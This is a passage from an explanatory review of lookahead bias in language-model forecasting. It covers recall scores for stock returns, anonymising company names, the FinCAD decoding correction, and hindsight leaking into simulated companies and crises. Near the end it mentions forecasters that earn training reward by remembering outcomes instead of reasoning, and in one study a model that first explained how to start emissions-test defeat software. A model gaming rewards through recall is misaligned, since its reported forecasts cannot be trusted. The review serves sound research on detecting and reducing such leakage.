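where *e* stands for the experienced economist and *y* for the young one. If leakage adds the same amount to both, the last bracket is zero and only the effect of experience remains. Stevanović supports this assumption by pointing out that the model, the data and the instructions are identical, and that the career histories mention only events before 2020.

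The experienced economist predicted higher inflation in every round. The table shows three of the four rounds. The forecasts and the gap are for the 2021 average, which includes the months already in the data. The last column divides the gap among the months the model still had to forecast.

| Data up to | Experienced | Young | Gap in points | Months left to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
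| January release | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 12 | 1.5 |
| April release | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 9 | 2.3 |
| October release | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 3 | 1.5 |

The assumption could fail if the two career histories lead the model to recall different information. The experienced economist's history mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and articles written after 2021 often compare that decade with the new surge in inflation. Mentioning these events could therefore lead the model to use more of what it learned about 2021, which would make *λ*ₑ larger than *λ*ᵧ and exaggerate the effect of experience.

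Stevanović discusses this risk and gives the shrinking gap as one reason to discount it, because the leaked outcome stays the same while the gap falls from 1.70 to 0.38. But much of that fall occurs because, by October, nine of the year's twelve months were already in the data and identical for both characters. For the remaining three months, the experienced economist forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. They disagreed about each unknown month as much as they had in January, so the shrinking gap is weak evidence against unequal leakage.

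The neutral forecasts are somewhat better evidence because they fell between the other two in every round. The 1970s vocabulary therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and the young economist's history must also have lowered the forecasts.

The assumption could also fail in a way that hides part of the effect. Suppose the outcome is 7% and leakage moves every forecast halfway towards it. Forecasts that would have been 4% and 2% without leakage become 5.5% and 4.5%. Leakage has added 1.5 points to the first and 2.5 points to the second, so the gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes the effect of leakage only if leakage adds the same amount to both.

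Even if the assumption holds, subtraction gives only the difference between the two characters' forecasts, not the inflation forecast that the evidence available in January 2021 justified. The young economist's forecast of 2.42% was close to what professionals were predicting at the time. That could mean that little knowledge of later inflation had leaked into it, or that the model had learned what economists were saying in early 2021 and repeated it.

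## Stock returns predicted from old news

On 28 July 2020 a news headline read "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The US government planned to lend the photography company $765 million to start a pharmaceutical business. The next day the shares closed up another 318%. If a language model is given the headline today and predicts a rise, it may have inferred the rise from the loan or recalled it from its training data.

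Gao, Jiang and Yan use this case in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* to show how a researcher might tell the two apart. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a December 2023 cutoff, whether Kodak's closing price on 29 July was up or down from the day before. The prompt included the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, but no news, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model put about 99.99% of its probability on "up".

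In a separate prompt, the model judged whether the headline was good or bad for the share price. It answered "good" with full confidence and explained that the loan "boosts prospects". That explanation contains no facts from after the headline was published, so an auditor who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong.

### A score for recall

Gao, Jiang and Yan turn the question without news into a score called Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

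LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down).

The model puts nearly all its probability on the three permitted answers, so LAP is roughly 1 − *P*(unknown). Kodak's LAP for 29 July is close to 1. Since the prompt contains no evidence about the day, any probability on the other two answers must come from training.

LAP measures whether the model commits to an answer, not whether the answer is right, so a model that split its probability evenly between "up" and "down" would also score 1. To check whether the answers contain real information, the researchers compared *P*(up) − *P*(down) with actual returns on the days after 91,357 Bloomberg headlines. The difference predicted returns (*t* = 3.53, where *t* is an estimate divided by its standard error and values above about 2 usually count as significant), but it did not predict them among company-days with below-median LAP.

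The link is weak, however. An increase of one standard deviation in this signal was associated with a return only 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation of returns. Kodak is therefore an extreme case, and on most days when the model predicts a direction, its answer is probably little better than a guess.

The first version of the paper, drafted in December 2025, instead measured recall by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the least likely fifth of the words in the prompt. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer words with a low probability, so a high average suggests that the headline was in the training data. But a model can recall a headline without recalling what followed, and the later version avoids this problem by using questions about the outcome itself.

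### When recall improves the forecast

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan build on Sarkar and Vafa's split of an outcome into *μ*, the best forecast the evidence allows, and *ε*, the part nobody could have predicted. They write a contaminated forecast as

forecast = *μ* + *γLε*,

where *L* is how much the model remembers about that company and date, and *γ* is how much of the memory gets into its forecasts. They then use LAP in place of *L* and estimate

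outcome = *β*₁ × forecast + *β*₂ × LAP + *β*₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error.

The last coefficient, *β*₃, is called an interaction. It is positive if the model's forecasts predict outcomes better where its recall is stronger, and the researchers treat a positive value as the sign of contamination.

They applied the test to two tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a headline was good, neutral or bad, and they compared its answer with the next day's return. In the second, it read the first 1,000 words of an earnings call and predicted whether the company's capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and equipment) would rise or fall.

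| | Headlines | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Return the next day | Capital expenditure two quarters later, as a share of assets |
| Sample | 1,587 companies, 2012–2023 | 106,994 company-quarters from 3,920 companies, 2006–2020 |
| Effect of the forecast alone | 0.21 points (*t* = 12.18) | 0.547 points (*t* = 16.69) |
| Interaction with LAP | 0.162 (*t* = 3.64) | 0.512 (*t* = 2.01) |
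| Gain from one standard deviation more LAP | 32% of the effect alone | 12% of the effect alone |
| Interaction after the cutoff | Not significant (*t* = 1.06) | Not significant (*t* = 1.35) |

A "good" headline predicted a return 0.141 points higher than a "neutral" one when LAP was 0, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. The evidence for capital expenditure is weaker. The *t*-statistic of 2.01 barely passes the usual threshold, and only 2.1% of company-quarters, or about 2,200, had a LAP above 0.5. The first version of the paper, which measured recall differently, reported the two gains as 37% and 19%.

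LAP falls to almost zero after the training cutoff. For headlines, its yearly average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, and in 2024 none of 7,806 recall questions produced a score above 0.0001. This drop is strong evidence that LAP reflects training text. The interaction also disappears after the cutoff, but that adds little evidence, because LAP was then almost zero for every company and the regression could not compare companies with high and low scores.

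The model's forecasts from headlines still predicted returns in 2024. A one-step increase in the model's judgment predicted a return 0.436 points higher, about twice the earlier effect, so the model can find useful information in news even when it has never read about the consequences. A researcher who only compared results before and after the cutoff would have seen an improvement and concluded that nothing had leaked.

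*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence of leakage in this kind of task. It tested small models trained with yearly cutoffs, and those whose training data covered the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 points of return per standard deviation.

### Doubts about the test

In *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, presented at a finance conference in May 2026, Jingyu He called the paper's evidence promising but objected to treating LAP as a direct observation of contamination, because the recall prompt and the forecast prompt are different. A model could recall Kodak's rally when asked about it and still base its forecast only on the headline. It could also answer "unknown" when given only a date, then recall the rally when the headline mentions the loan.

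The "unknown" answer is a weak point because models are unreliable at reporting what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* showed that most leading models understate their knowledge, but that some claims of knowledge extend up to seven quarters past the point where measured knowledge ends. LAP is more sensitive because it uses the probability of "unknown" rather than the stated answer, but it can still err in both directions.

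Fame could also explain the interaction. Models remember dramatic events best, and share prices react more strongly to news in dramatic times. The 2020 peak in LAP coincided with the pandemic's market turmoil. The regression controls for the average return of each company and each day, but not for headlines moving prices more in a crisis. Jingyu He suggests comparing companies of similar prominence, and repeating the recall question with the wrong date or the wrong company. If the interaction remained with the wrong date, memory of the particular day could not be the cause.

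There is also a mathematical objection. Let *c* = *γL* be the share of the unpredictable part that leaks into the forecast. In the contamination model, the slope of the outcome on the forecast is

(Var *μ* + *c* Var *ε*) / (Var *μ* + *c*² Var *ε*).

The slope is 1 both when nothing leaks and when everything leaks, because a fully leaked forecast equals the outcome. With equal variances, it is 1.2 at *c* = 0.5. A test for a steeper slope can therefore miss perfect recall, the worst case. The later version of the paper adds the condition that the slope must not fall as recall rises, and says that the test can detect contamination but not measure it.

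This objection matters less for the headline results than for the theory. Llama's judgments took only three values, so if it had memorized every outcome, "good" would have preceded every rise and the slope would have increased. The interaction is reasonable evidence that memory contributed to the headline forecasts. How much it contributed is still unknown, and detecting leakage does not remove it.

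### Taking the company out of the text

Since Kodak's name and the date are enough for a model to recall what happened, one remedy is to hide them. In 2023, researchers replaced the company names in news headlines and compared trading strategies based on the original and anonymised versions. They expected the original headlines to do better within the training period, because the model had already seen the outcomes. Instead, the anonymised headlines did better, especially for large companies. The researchers attributed this to a "distraction effect", in which a model's general associations with a famous company interfere with its reading of the news.

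Replacing a name often fails to hide the company. "Company A triples on loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients" still points to Kodak for anyone who remembers the story. Engelberg, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, survey the remedies used in finance and concentrate on a more thorough form of anonymisation called entity neutering. (The other remedy they cover is to train models only on text from before each forecast date.)

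Engelberg, Manela and colleagues introduced entity neutering in 2025. According to the Universidad de Chile's abstract for a seminar on the method, a language model first masks the terms that identify the company, then paraphrases the text. A second, independent model then tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model repeats both steps until the second model fails.

For Kodak, an invented result might read: "A company's shares rose sharply after it obtained a loan to enter a new line of business." This probably hides the company's identity, but it also omits the size of the rise, the government's role and the pandemic, all of which an investor could have used on 28 July.

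The researchers tested the procedure on more than 500,000 financial news articles. ChatGPT and other models identified the company from the neutered text no more often than chance. For articles the models could not identify, the sentiment they extracted from the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time, and the two versions predicted returns about equally well.

Those last two figures leave out the articles that a model could still identify. Stories like Kodak's are the most likely to be left out, because a unique event is hard to disguise, and they are also where leakage is worst. The check can also miss leakage when a model fails to name the company. A model that cannot tell which airline an article describes may still infer that the month is February 2020 and predict a fall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could often reconstruct both companies and dates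 from masked text.

### What else the anonymised text loses

Anonymisation can remove legitimate evidence even when it hides a company's identity perfectly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may suggest careful cost control. After anonymisation, both announcements become the statement that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees.

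To measure how much evidence anonymising removes, they used earnings calls from after the models' training cutoff. A model cannot have read the outcomes of these calls, so if it forecasts worse from the anonymised text, that is because the text has lost evidence, not because the model can no longer recall the outcome. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each call how likely S&P was to downgrade the company's credit rating. It made separate estimates from the original text, a version in which software had replaced names and numbers with placeholders, and a version produced by entity neutering.

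All three scores predicted downgrades over the next twelve months, but the score from the original text predicted them best. When a regression included both the original and anonymised scores, the anonymised ones added nothing significant. The larger GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini gave broadly similar results.

Sentiment from the original calls also explained stock returns around the announcement better than sentiment from either anonymised version. The anonymised measures kept some information of their own, but their coefficients fell by about two thirds when the regression included the original measure. The original text did better for short news headlines too.

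Wu and colleagues then restored one kind of detail at a time to the placeholder version. Restoring numbers and the names of companies and people recovered much more of the lost signal than restoring places or other details. But exact figures and names also let a model recognise a company, so removing them to prevent recognition loses signal too.

They also asked the model to judge ten separate credit risks and quote its evidence for each. About 41% of the loss arose because anonymisation removed a passage or led the model to cite a different one, and the other 59% because the model cited the same passage but judged it differently. Checking that the important passages remain after anonymisation would therefore miss more than half of the loss.

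The seminar abstract interprets the difference in return prediction between original and neutered text as an upper bound on lookahead bias. The difference in fact combines at least three effects:

original − anonymised = leakage + lost evidence − distraction.

Lost evidence loosens the bound but leaves it valid, while distraction can make it invalid. If leakage raises performance on the original text by 5 units, distraction lowers it by 6, and lost evidence adds 3 to the difference, the difference is only 2, well below the true leakage.

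Wu and colleagues found little sign of leakage in their own task when they added calls from November 2022 to October 2023, just before the cutoff. This is a mild test because they counted downgrades over the twelve months after each call, and for almost all of these calls part of that period fell after the cutoff. The result therefore does not show that leakage is small for calls from 2010.

Their "anonymisation gap" helps researchers who have no later data. It measures how far a document's anonymised score is from the value predicted from its original score. Documents with large gaps had less reliable anonymised scores. In a backtest on old text, however, a large gap could also mean that anonymisation had removed a leaked outcome.

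Jingyu He proposes a test that would help to separate these cases. The researcher subtracts the masked-text forecast from the full-text forecast, then checks whether the difference points towards the outcome that the model recalled when given only the name and date. If hiding Kodak's name lowers its forecast, and hiding the names of companies that fell raises theirs, masking is probably removing memory. If forecasts change in no particular direction, masking is probably removing evidence or adding noise. Together, this test and the one on calls after the cutoff would check whether anonymisation removes the model's memory of the outcome while keeping the evidence.

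### Subtracting memory while the model answers

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) changes how the model chooses its words, leaving the text and the model unchanged. Its method, FinCAD, adapts context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues devised in 2024 to make models rely more on a supplied document and less on what they learned in training.

Before writing each word, a language model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model twice for each word, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that asks only for memories of the same stock and date. It then combines the two sets of scores:

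probabilities = softmax[(1 + *α*) × scores with data − *α* × scores from memory].

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *α* = 0 leaves the model's answer unchanged.

The subtraction does less than it seems to. Suppose that the evidence contributes *e* to the score for "buy" relative to "sell", that memory contributes *m*, and that the memory prompt brings out *k* times as much memory as the ordinary prompt does. The result is

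(1 + *α*)(*e* + *m*) − *αkm* = (1 + *α*)*e* + (1 + *α* − *αk*)*m*.

If *k* = 1, the memory term is still *m*, and the formula only amplifies the evidence. If *α* = 1, the memory term disappears only if the second prompt brings out twice as much memory as the first.

For example, suppose the evidence points slightly towards selling (*e* = −0.5) and memory points strongly towards buying (*m* = 2). Evidence alone would give "buy" a probability of 38%, but the ordinary answer gives it 82%. With *α* = 1, FinCAD lowers this to 73% if *k* = 1 and to 27% if *k* = 2. The 27% favours the right action but is lower than the 38% from evidence alone, because the formula has doubled the weight of the evidence. The method may therefore be better suited to deciding whether to buy or sell than to estimating a contemporary probability. Real models do not add evidence and memory this neatly, but the example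 shows why the memory prompt matters so much.

Li and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for a strong memory prompt. The program starts with a plain request to recall what the training data contained about a company, then generates other wordings. It tests each wording on up to 200 pairs of stocks and dates from 2005 to 2015, chosen because the price moved at least 5% over the following quarter. The model gets no financial data and has to say whether the price went up or down, and the program picks the wording that produces the most correct answers. The final choice is based on a fifth of the examples, or about 40, which is too few to separate wordings of similar quality.

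### Deciding how much to subtract

A fixed *α* would be too weak for a date the model has memorized well and would distort its answer for a date it has memorized nothing about. FinCAD therefore sets *α* separately for each stock and date. It has the model complete a sentence about whether the stock went up or down after that date, and measures the uncertainty of the answer, *H*, which ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even split between up and down).

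Certainty alone does not prove memory, since a model may simply believe that Nvidia's shares always rise. Before each backtest, FinCAD asks the same question for 12 other dates and records the model's average uncertainty about the stock, *H̄*, and how much that uncertainty varies, *σ*. Apart from an upper limit, the strength is

*α* = *α*max × min(1, *σ*/*σ*ref) × max(0, (*H̄* − *H*)/*Δ*),

where *α*max sets the scale and *σ*ref and *Δ* are reference values for each model. The correction is large only when the model's certainty varies from date to date and is unusually high on this one.

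FinCAD would strongly correct a model that was usually unsure about Kodak but certain about 29 July 2020. If the model gave the same confident answer for every date, the correction would be close to zero. This preserves the model's general opinions about a company. But FinCAD would also fail to correct for memory if the model remembered every quarter of a famous stock equally well, because it would then be equally certain on every date.

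### Five models and five winning stocks

Li and colleagues tested FinCAD on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the stocks of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Each model read a summary of recent prices and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The table shows what $100,000 became between 2010 and 2020, in thousands of dollars, for the two largest models. The second column is for an investor who bought the shares and kept them.

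| Stock | Buy and keep | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen with FinCAD | Phi-4-14B | Phi with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 | 1,300 | 813 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 | 548 | 554 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 | 1,109 | 893 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 | 4,646 | 3,610 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 | 934 | 773 |

FinCAD lowered Qwen's results by 45.4% on average and Phi's by 19.1%. The largest average reduction among the five models was 67.1%, for one of the three smaller models.

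These reductions do not prove that FinCAD removed memory of the outcomes. All five stocks rose at least sixfold, so anything that made a model hold fewer shares, even random noise, would probably have lowered its returns. Without FinCAD, Qwen never beat the investor who did nothing, and Phi clearly did so only for Netflix, so the models either lacked detailed memories of price movements or used them poorly. A more informative sample would include companies whose shares collapsed. A model with hindsight would avoid losses on those shares. Successfully removing its hindsight would make it lose money, whereas random noise that made it hold fewer shares might reduce its losses.

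The companies are also famous because they succeeded, which is another case of the survivorship problem. Li and colleagues added smaller companies. For Qwen, the reduction was 26.7% for the mid-sized Pool and only 0.9% for the brewer Boston Beer, which fits the idea that models memorize less about obscure stocks. For Phi, the order was reversed, with a gain of 3.0% for Pool and a reduction of 18.8% for Boston Beer. Both stocks also rose severalfold, and each result comes from a single run of a randomized process.

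In 2025, after the models' cutoffs, FinCAD changed little. Phi's correction was zero on every trading day, so its results were identical with and without the method, and Qwen's results changed for only two of the five stocks. This shows that the adaptive rule mostly switches the correction off when there is nothing to remember, but not that the correction preserves legitimate evidence when it is on. One test would be to apply Qwen's average correction strength from 2010–2020, which was 1.06, to the 2025 data. There would be no memory to remove, so any harm to the results would come from lost evidence, as in the test of anonymised earnings calls.

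The researchers checked for broader damage by running the models with a fixed correction on five general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For four of the models, the change in average accuracy ranged from a 1.7-point drop to a 2.2-point gain. The fifth, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, lost 4.3 points on average and 21.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. These tests give little evidence of whether a corrected model still interprets financial data properly.

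The last experiment ranked 11 models by the Sharpe ratio (return divided by risk) they achieved when trading a fund that follows the S&P 500. If hindsight inflates some models' results for 2010–2020, removing it should bring the ranking for those years closer to the ranking for 2025. FinCAD raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.779 to 0.846. Replacing company names and tickers instead lowered it to 0.547, and strengthening the instruction to ignore later information lowered it to 0.482.

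The gain depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second on the old data but seventh in 2025. FinCAD lowered its rank on the old data to fifth. Without Qwen, the correlation calculated from the published Sharpe ratios is about 0.94 without FinCAD and 0.89 with it, so the method makes the match slightly worse for the other ten models. A single year of trading in one fund is also a noisy standard for comparison.

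FinCAD needs access to a model's internal scores, which many commercial services provide only in part or not at all. Li and colleagues did not test it on models with more than 14 billion parameters. They describe it as a partial remedy and acknowledge that they have no true record of what each model remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument about identification also applies here, since researchers cannot tell from a lower return what the same model would have done without the memory.

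## Simulated organisations that relive past decades

In a simulation of a company, a government or a war, a language model generates a series of events, and each one becomes part of the starting point for the next. Hindsight can enter at every step, so an effect too small to notice in a single forecast, such as one of a share price, can change the outcome of a long simulation.

### How the shifts compound

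Suppose history followed a path of five steps, and at the time each step had a 50% probability, given the ones before it. The chance of the whole path was 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If text written after the events raises the model's probability for each step to 75%, the chance becomes 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, more than seven times as high. Out of 1,000 simulated runs, about 237 would repeat history instead of 31. A researcher who counted them would conclude that the real course of events had been much more likely than it was.

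| Probability of each historical step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.10% |
| 55% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 75% | 23.7% | 5.6% |

Few people would notice a single forecast that gave the historical outcome a 55% chance instead of 50%. Repeated over ten steps, the same error makes the historical path 2.6 times as likely. The probability of the path on which every step goes the other way falls by an even larger factor. If the forecasts give the historical outcome 75% instead of 50% at each of five steps, the probability of that opposite path falls from 3.1% to 0.1%.

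This calculation assumes that the shift is equally strong at every step. The shift may weaken once a run leaves the historical path, because the model's memories then fit the situation less well. Knowing the result also does not always affect the small decisions that lead to it, as the simulated voters showed.

However, giving the model a role from the period does not reliably stop it from using later knowledge. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues in which models playing characters revealed knowledge from after the characters' time.

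### A company that starts again in every era

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, put one simulated company through nine eras of technology, the first beginning in January 1990 and the last in 2040. The company starts with $1.5 million and a single instruction, to become the most important company each era could produce, even if that means ending its current business. The first six eras, which begin between 1990 and 2020, have known outcomes, the seventh covers the present, and the last two are forecasts.

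A language model plays every role in the simulation. Each era begins with a dated briefing. Three departments write memos with two proposals each, a critic called the Red Team attacks the proposals, and a chief executive decides what the company will build. A judge then describes what really happened and gives the company separate ratings from 0 to 10 for how well it identified the coming shift, its timing, its choice of what to build, its willingness to reinvent itself, and its freedom from hindsight. The judge also adds lessons to a "Playbook" that the departments must consult in later eras, and writes the next briefing.

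Every briefing resets the simulated world to real history, so it cannot drift away from what happened. Only the company's assets, identity and Playbook carry over. Hindsight could still build up through the Playbook, because the model writing lessons in the 1996 era was trained on text from later decades and may favour lessons that will be useful in 2020.

### How a choice of old facts can reveal the winner

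Ghosh defines two kinds of leakage. Let *I* be all the information dated before an era begins, and *O* everything that happens during it. The briefing *B* is a selection from *I*, and the company bases its decision *D* on the briefing, the Playbook and its current state.

- **Hindsight leakage** occurs when *D* depends on *O* through what the model learned in training, and not through *B*.
- **Briefing-selection leakage** occurs when every fact in *B* belongs to *I*, but the choice of facts depends on *O*.

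One of the 1990 briefings, for example, presents a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a sign of where technology was heading. The proposal existed by then, so the briefing could include it. But it was one of many technical proposals of its time, and it stands out today because it led to the World Wide Web.

In an invented example, 50 projects look equally promising in January 1990, one of them will transform the industry, and a briefing has room for five. Each project in the briefing has a 2% chance of being the winner if the writer chooses without hindsight, but a 20% chance if the writer knows the winner and always includes it. Checking the date of every fact would not detect this difference, because it comes from the choice of projects.

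Archives that keep what later mattered introduce hindsight bias, and the design of the simulation adds to it. The judge writes each new briefing after describing how the previous era ended, and the underlying model's training data covers the decades that follow.

In this run, the hint had little effect on the company, which began with support records for office networks, treated the Web as an option for later, and never built a product in fifty simulated years.

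### Why rising scores do not show learning

If the Playbook helped, the company should make better decisions over time. In the four runs, it did score higher in the last three historical eras than in the first three, by 4.3 to 10 points out of 100.

But the company tended to score higher in eras where the judge saw more hindsight. The judge rated freedom from hindsight on a scale where 10 means no hindsight. After Ghosh removed the differences between runs, the correlation between this rating and the total score was −0.58 over 24 eras.

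One explanation is that the company learned, and that later eras happened to be harder to judge. Another is that the model recalls recent technology history best, so it names the winners more easily and loses only a few points for doing so. The correlation does not show which explanation is right, because two quantities that both change over time can be correlated even if neither affects the other, and the hindsight rating is itself a model's estimate. But the rise in scores is not good evidence of learning, because recall would produce it too.

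The correlation is also somewhat stronger evidence than it looks. Ghosh's recalculated totals add up the five ratings, so freedom from hindsight raises the total and should push the correlation upwards. The correlation was still negative in every run, though each run has only six historical eras.

Penalising hindsight caused a different distortion. In one run, the Red Team set numerical conditions for every project, such as stopping unless at least 3 of 10 managers confirmed a problem. The company spent five decades on small manual trials. It also had the highest average score of the four in the historical eras and the best rating for freedom from hindsight, because it said little about the future that a judge could mark down.

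### Naming the winner without choosing it

In all 24 historical eras, the judge rated the company higher for recognising the coming shift than for choosing what to build, by 1.9 points on average. This suggests that knowledge of the outcome did not alone determine what the company built. The table covers five eras of the first run.

| Era begins | Named in a memo | What the board chose | Where the judge said the value went |
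|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hypertext and an index across networks | A gateway for mail and addresses | Operating systems, routers and internet access, then the browser and index |
| 1996 | Search ranking based on clicks | An exchange for business documents | Search and paid listings |
| 2002 | Contextual matching | A record of sales across channels | Advertising auctions, social networks, cloud and mobile |
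| 2008 | A revival of neural networks | An exchange for actions inside apps | Auctions of app-install advertising run by platforms |
| 2014 | Deep learning on graphics chips | A content-moderation service | Chips, computing power and labelled data |

The table omits 2020 because a service outage stopped the simulation and the human operator wrote that board decision. The operator's condition for changing course was the arrival of "a public model at least ten times larger than Megatron" that worked from prompts alone. GPT-3, released five months into the era, fits that description. The operator, like the model, already knew about GPT-3, so the condition reflects human hindsight.

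Ghosh attributes the boards' choices to a preference for products close to the company's existing assets, which management researchers have often found in real firms. The rules may also explain the choices, because a board that immediately chose the browser in 1990 would risk a penalty for hindsight. The model may therefore have avoided the browser because its training data included the browser's later success.

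The memos seem more likely to reflect leakage than the decisions do. A strategist in January 2008 could have listed neural networks as something to watch, but few did. Estimating how often a simulated department without hindsight would have named them would require memos from a model trained only on text from before 2008.

Ghosh, the sole author, ran the simulation four times over two days in September 2026, using two models. In every run, the same model played both the company and the judge. The three later runs probably had access to records of the first, and one of them reused the first run's company names in four eras. The results illustrate how leakage can enter a simulation, but they are weak evidence of how large the leakage is.

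Ghosh also proposes two controls. In one, the simulated company would go through an era with an invented history of technology, so any hindsight the judge reports must be a false alarm. In the other, the company would go through an era after the model's training cutoff. Nobody has run either control yet, though other researchers have tried both ideas in different settings.

### Disguising a real event

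A simulation can use a real event without identifying it. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model give advice, projected chains of events that might follow from it, and used them to revise the advice. They tested this method on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, leaving out the year and all names. In the prompt, the head of a car company's engineering team asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass.

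The model's first answer explained how to start. The simulation then projected regulatory investigations and a public outcry, and the revised answer strongly advised against the plan.

The disguised case is easy to recognise because it keeps the scandal's best-known feature, software that detects an emissions test. Sun and colleagues report no check of whether the model recognised it. They also chose a scheme that ended in disaster, so a simulator that predicted a scandal after every dishonest shortcut would pass. The test needs comparison cases in which no scandal followed. The method also does not produce a contemporary probability, because it labels each event's likelihood only as low, medium or high.

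In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised events more systematically. They built timelines of five real events, including a US tariff dispute and the threatened delisting of the computer maker Super Micro. In each timeline, they replaced every name and shifted all the dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. They released a timeline only if three models all failed to identify the event.

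GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 75.0 points out of 100. Answering 50% to every probability question would score 50 on that part of the test. Restoring the real names and dates raised the score on the probability questions by only 1.0 point on average.

That small gain is encouraging, but it could also be small because the tested models had already recognised the disguised events, or because famous names distracted them, as company names did in the tests on financial news.

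The disguise keeps the order of events and the time between them, but removes much of what people knew about the participants. For example, it hides which president announced a tariff, so a forecaster cannot consider how often that president has backed down. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of information loss in anonymised earnings calls.

The scoring also makes these results a poor guide to how probable events were at the time. It uses the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while one who says 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Wang and colleagues got the same ranking of models when they rescored the answers with Brier scores, but a ranking does not show whether the probabilities were justified.

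### Crises that began after the cutoff

An event does not need to be disguised if it happened after the model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026) studied the Middle East conflict that broke out in late February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all five models they tested. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. For each question, they gave the models news published before the corresponding moment.

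The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and a constant 50% scores 0.5. It was 0.79 for questions about economic effects and 0.67 for those about political signals. The score uses absolute error, so it too rewards exaggeration. The conflict was still going on when the researchers wrote, at least a week later. They counted events that had not yet occurred as not having happened, so some of those answers may since have changed.

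This design keeps real names, news and confusion, and largely prevents the model from recalling the outcome from its weights. Later information can still reach the model in other ways. In an answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The model could not have learned this in training. It may have been repeating speculation in the press, or one of the articles may have contained text that an editor added after its publication date.

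The researchers also chose the 11 points with hindsight, by asking five people who were in the region which moments they remembered most vividly and combining their answers with a review of the news. This is close to briefing-selection leakage, because asking about a development suggests that it turned out to matter.

Real news also replaces the model's own predictions at every point, so its errors cannot accumulate as they would in a simulation. The same is true of *FutureSim* (2026), which moves agents through January to March 2026 one day at a time and adds each day's articles as they go. On 229 of its 330 questions, the final top prediction was wrong in all four leading models' runs. In such replays, the world continues as it really did whatever the agent predicts. This works for testing a forecaster but not for simulating a company whose decisions should change its market.

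Time is the greater limit, because a few months of events after a model's training cutoff can test its response to a crisis but not a strategy that takes six years to succeed or fail.

### Markets and crises that never happened

In *To Trade or Not to Trade*, Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025) tested trading models on a synthetic version of the S&P 500 for the first half of 2023. A commercial simulator generated prices with the statistical properties of real ones, along with news stories that mixed real events with fictional ones, such as a cyberattack on financial infrastructure and a blocked pharmaceutical merger.

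The researchers used this test even though their other tests already covered dates after the models' cutoffs. They worried that training could still influence the models' views of unseen events, for example by teaching them that central banks usually change interest rates in small steps. But such knowledge is legitimate, since a trader in 2023 had it too.

An investor who held the synthetic index lost $99 of $1,000. Given only the news, six of the seven models lost less than that, and none made a profit. The real index rose by about 16% in the same months, so a model that relied on its memory of 2023 would have done badly. The results do not measure how much memory affected the models, because the researchers did not also run them on the real prices from those months. In a falling market, any model that held fewer shares would also have lost less.

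The synthetic market keeps the size and pattern of price movements, but its news may fit those movements too closely. The simulator matches stories to price changes, whereas real prices often move without a clear reason. Several of the researchers also work for Simudyne, which sells the simulator.

A simulation can also start from real history and force one part of it to change. *From Script to Stage* (2025) simulated the 13-day Cuban missile crisis and made "Kennedy" take a consistently hard line. The simulated crisis escalated to limited conflict, with local fighting but no full-scale war. The model can therefore depart from history when a researcher forces it to. It is harder to establish how often it should do so unforced, and there is no record to check the alternative ending against. That ending is not free of hindsight either, because historians have written for decades about how the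 crisis could have gone wrong.

### Training on invented outcomes

Invented events could also serve as training material. Developers who train a forecaster on old questions reward it for correct answers, so a model that remembers the outcome can earn the reward without finding or reasoning about evidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding versions of past events that end differently, so that remembering the real outcome no longer reliably earns the reward.

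Their example is the third launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket in March 2024, which they count as a success. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a date on which the outcome was still uncertain, such as a day in January when the model gives success a 60% chance.
2. Keep the real articles up to that date, then generate fictional ones that lead towards a failure, such as reports of problems in an engine test.
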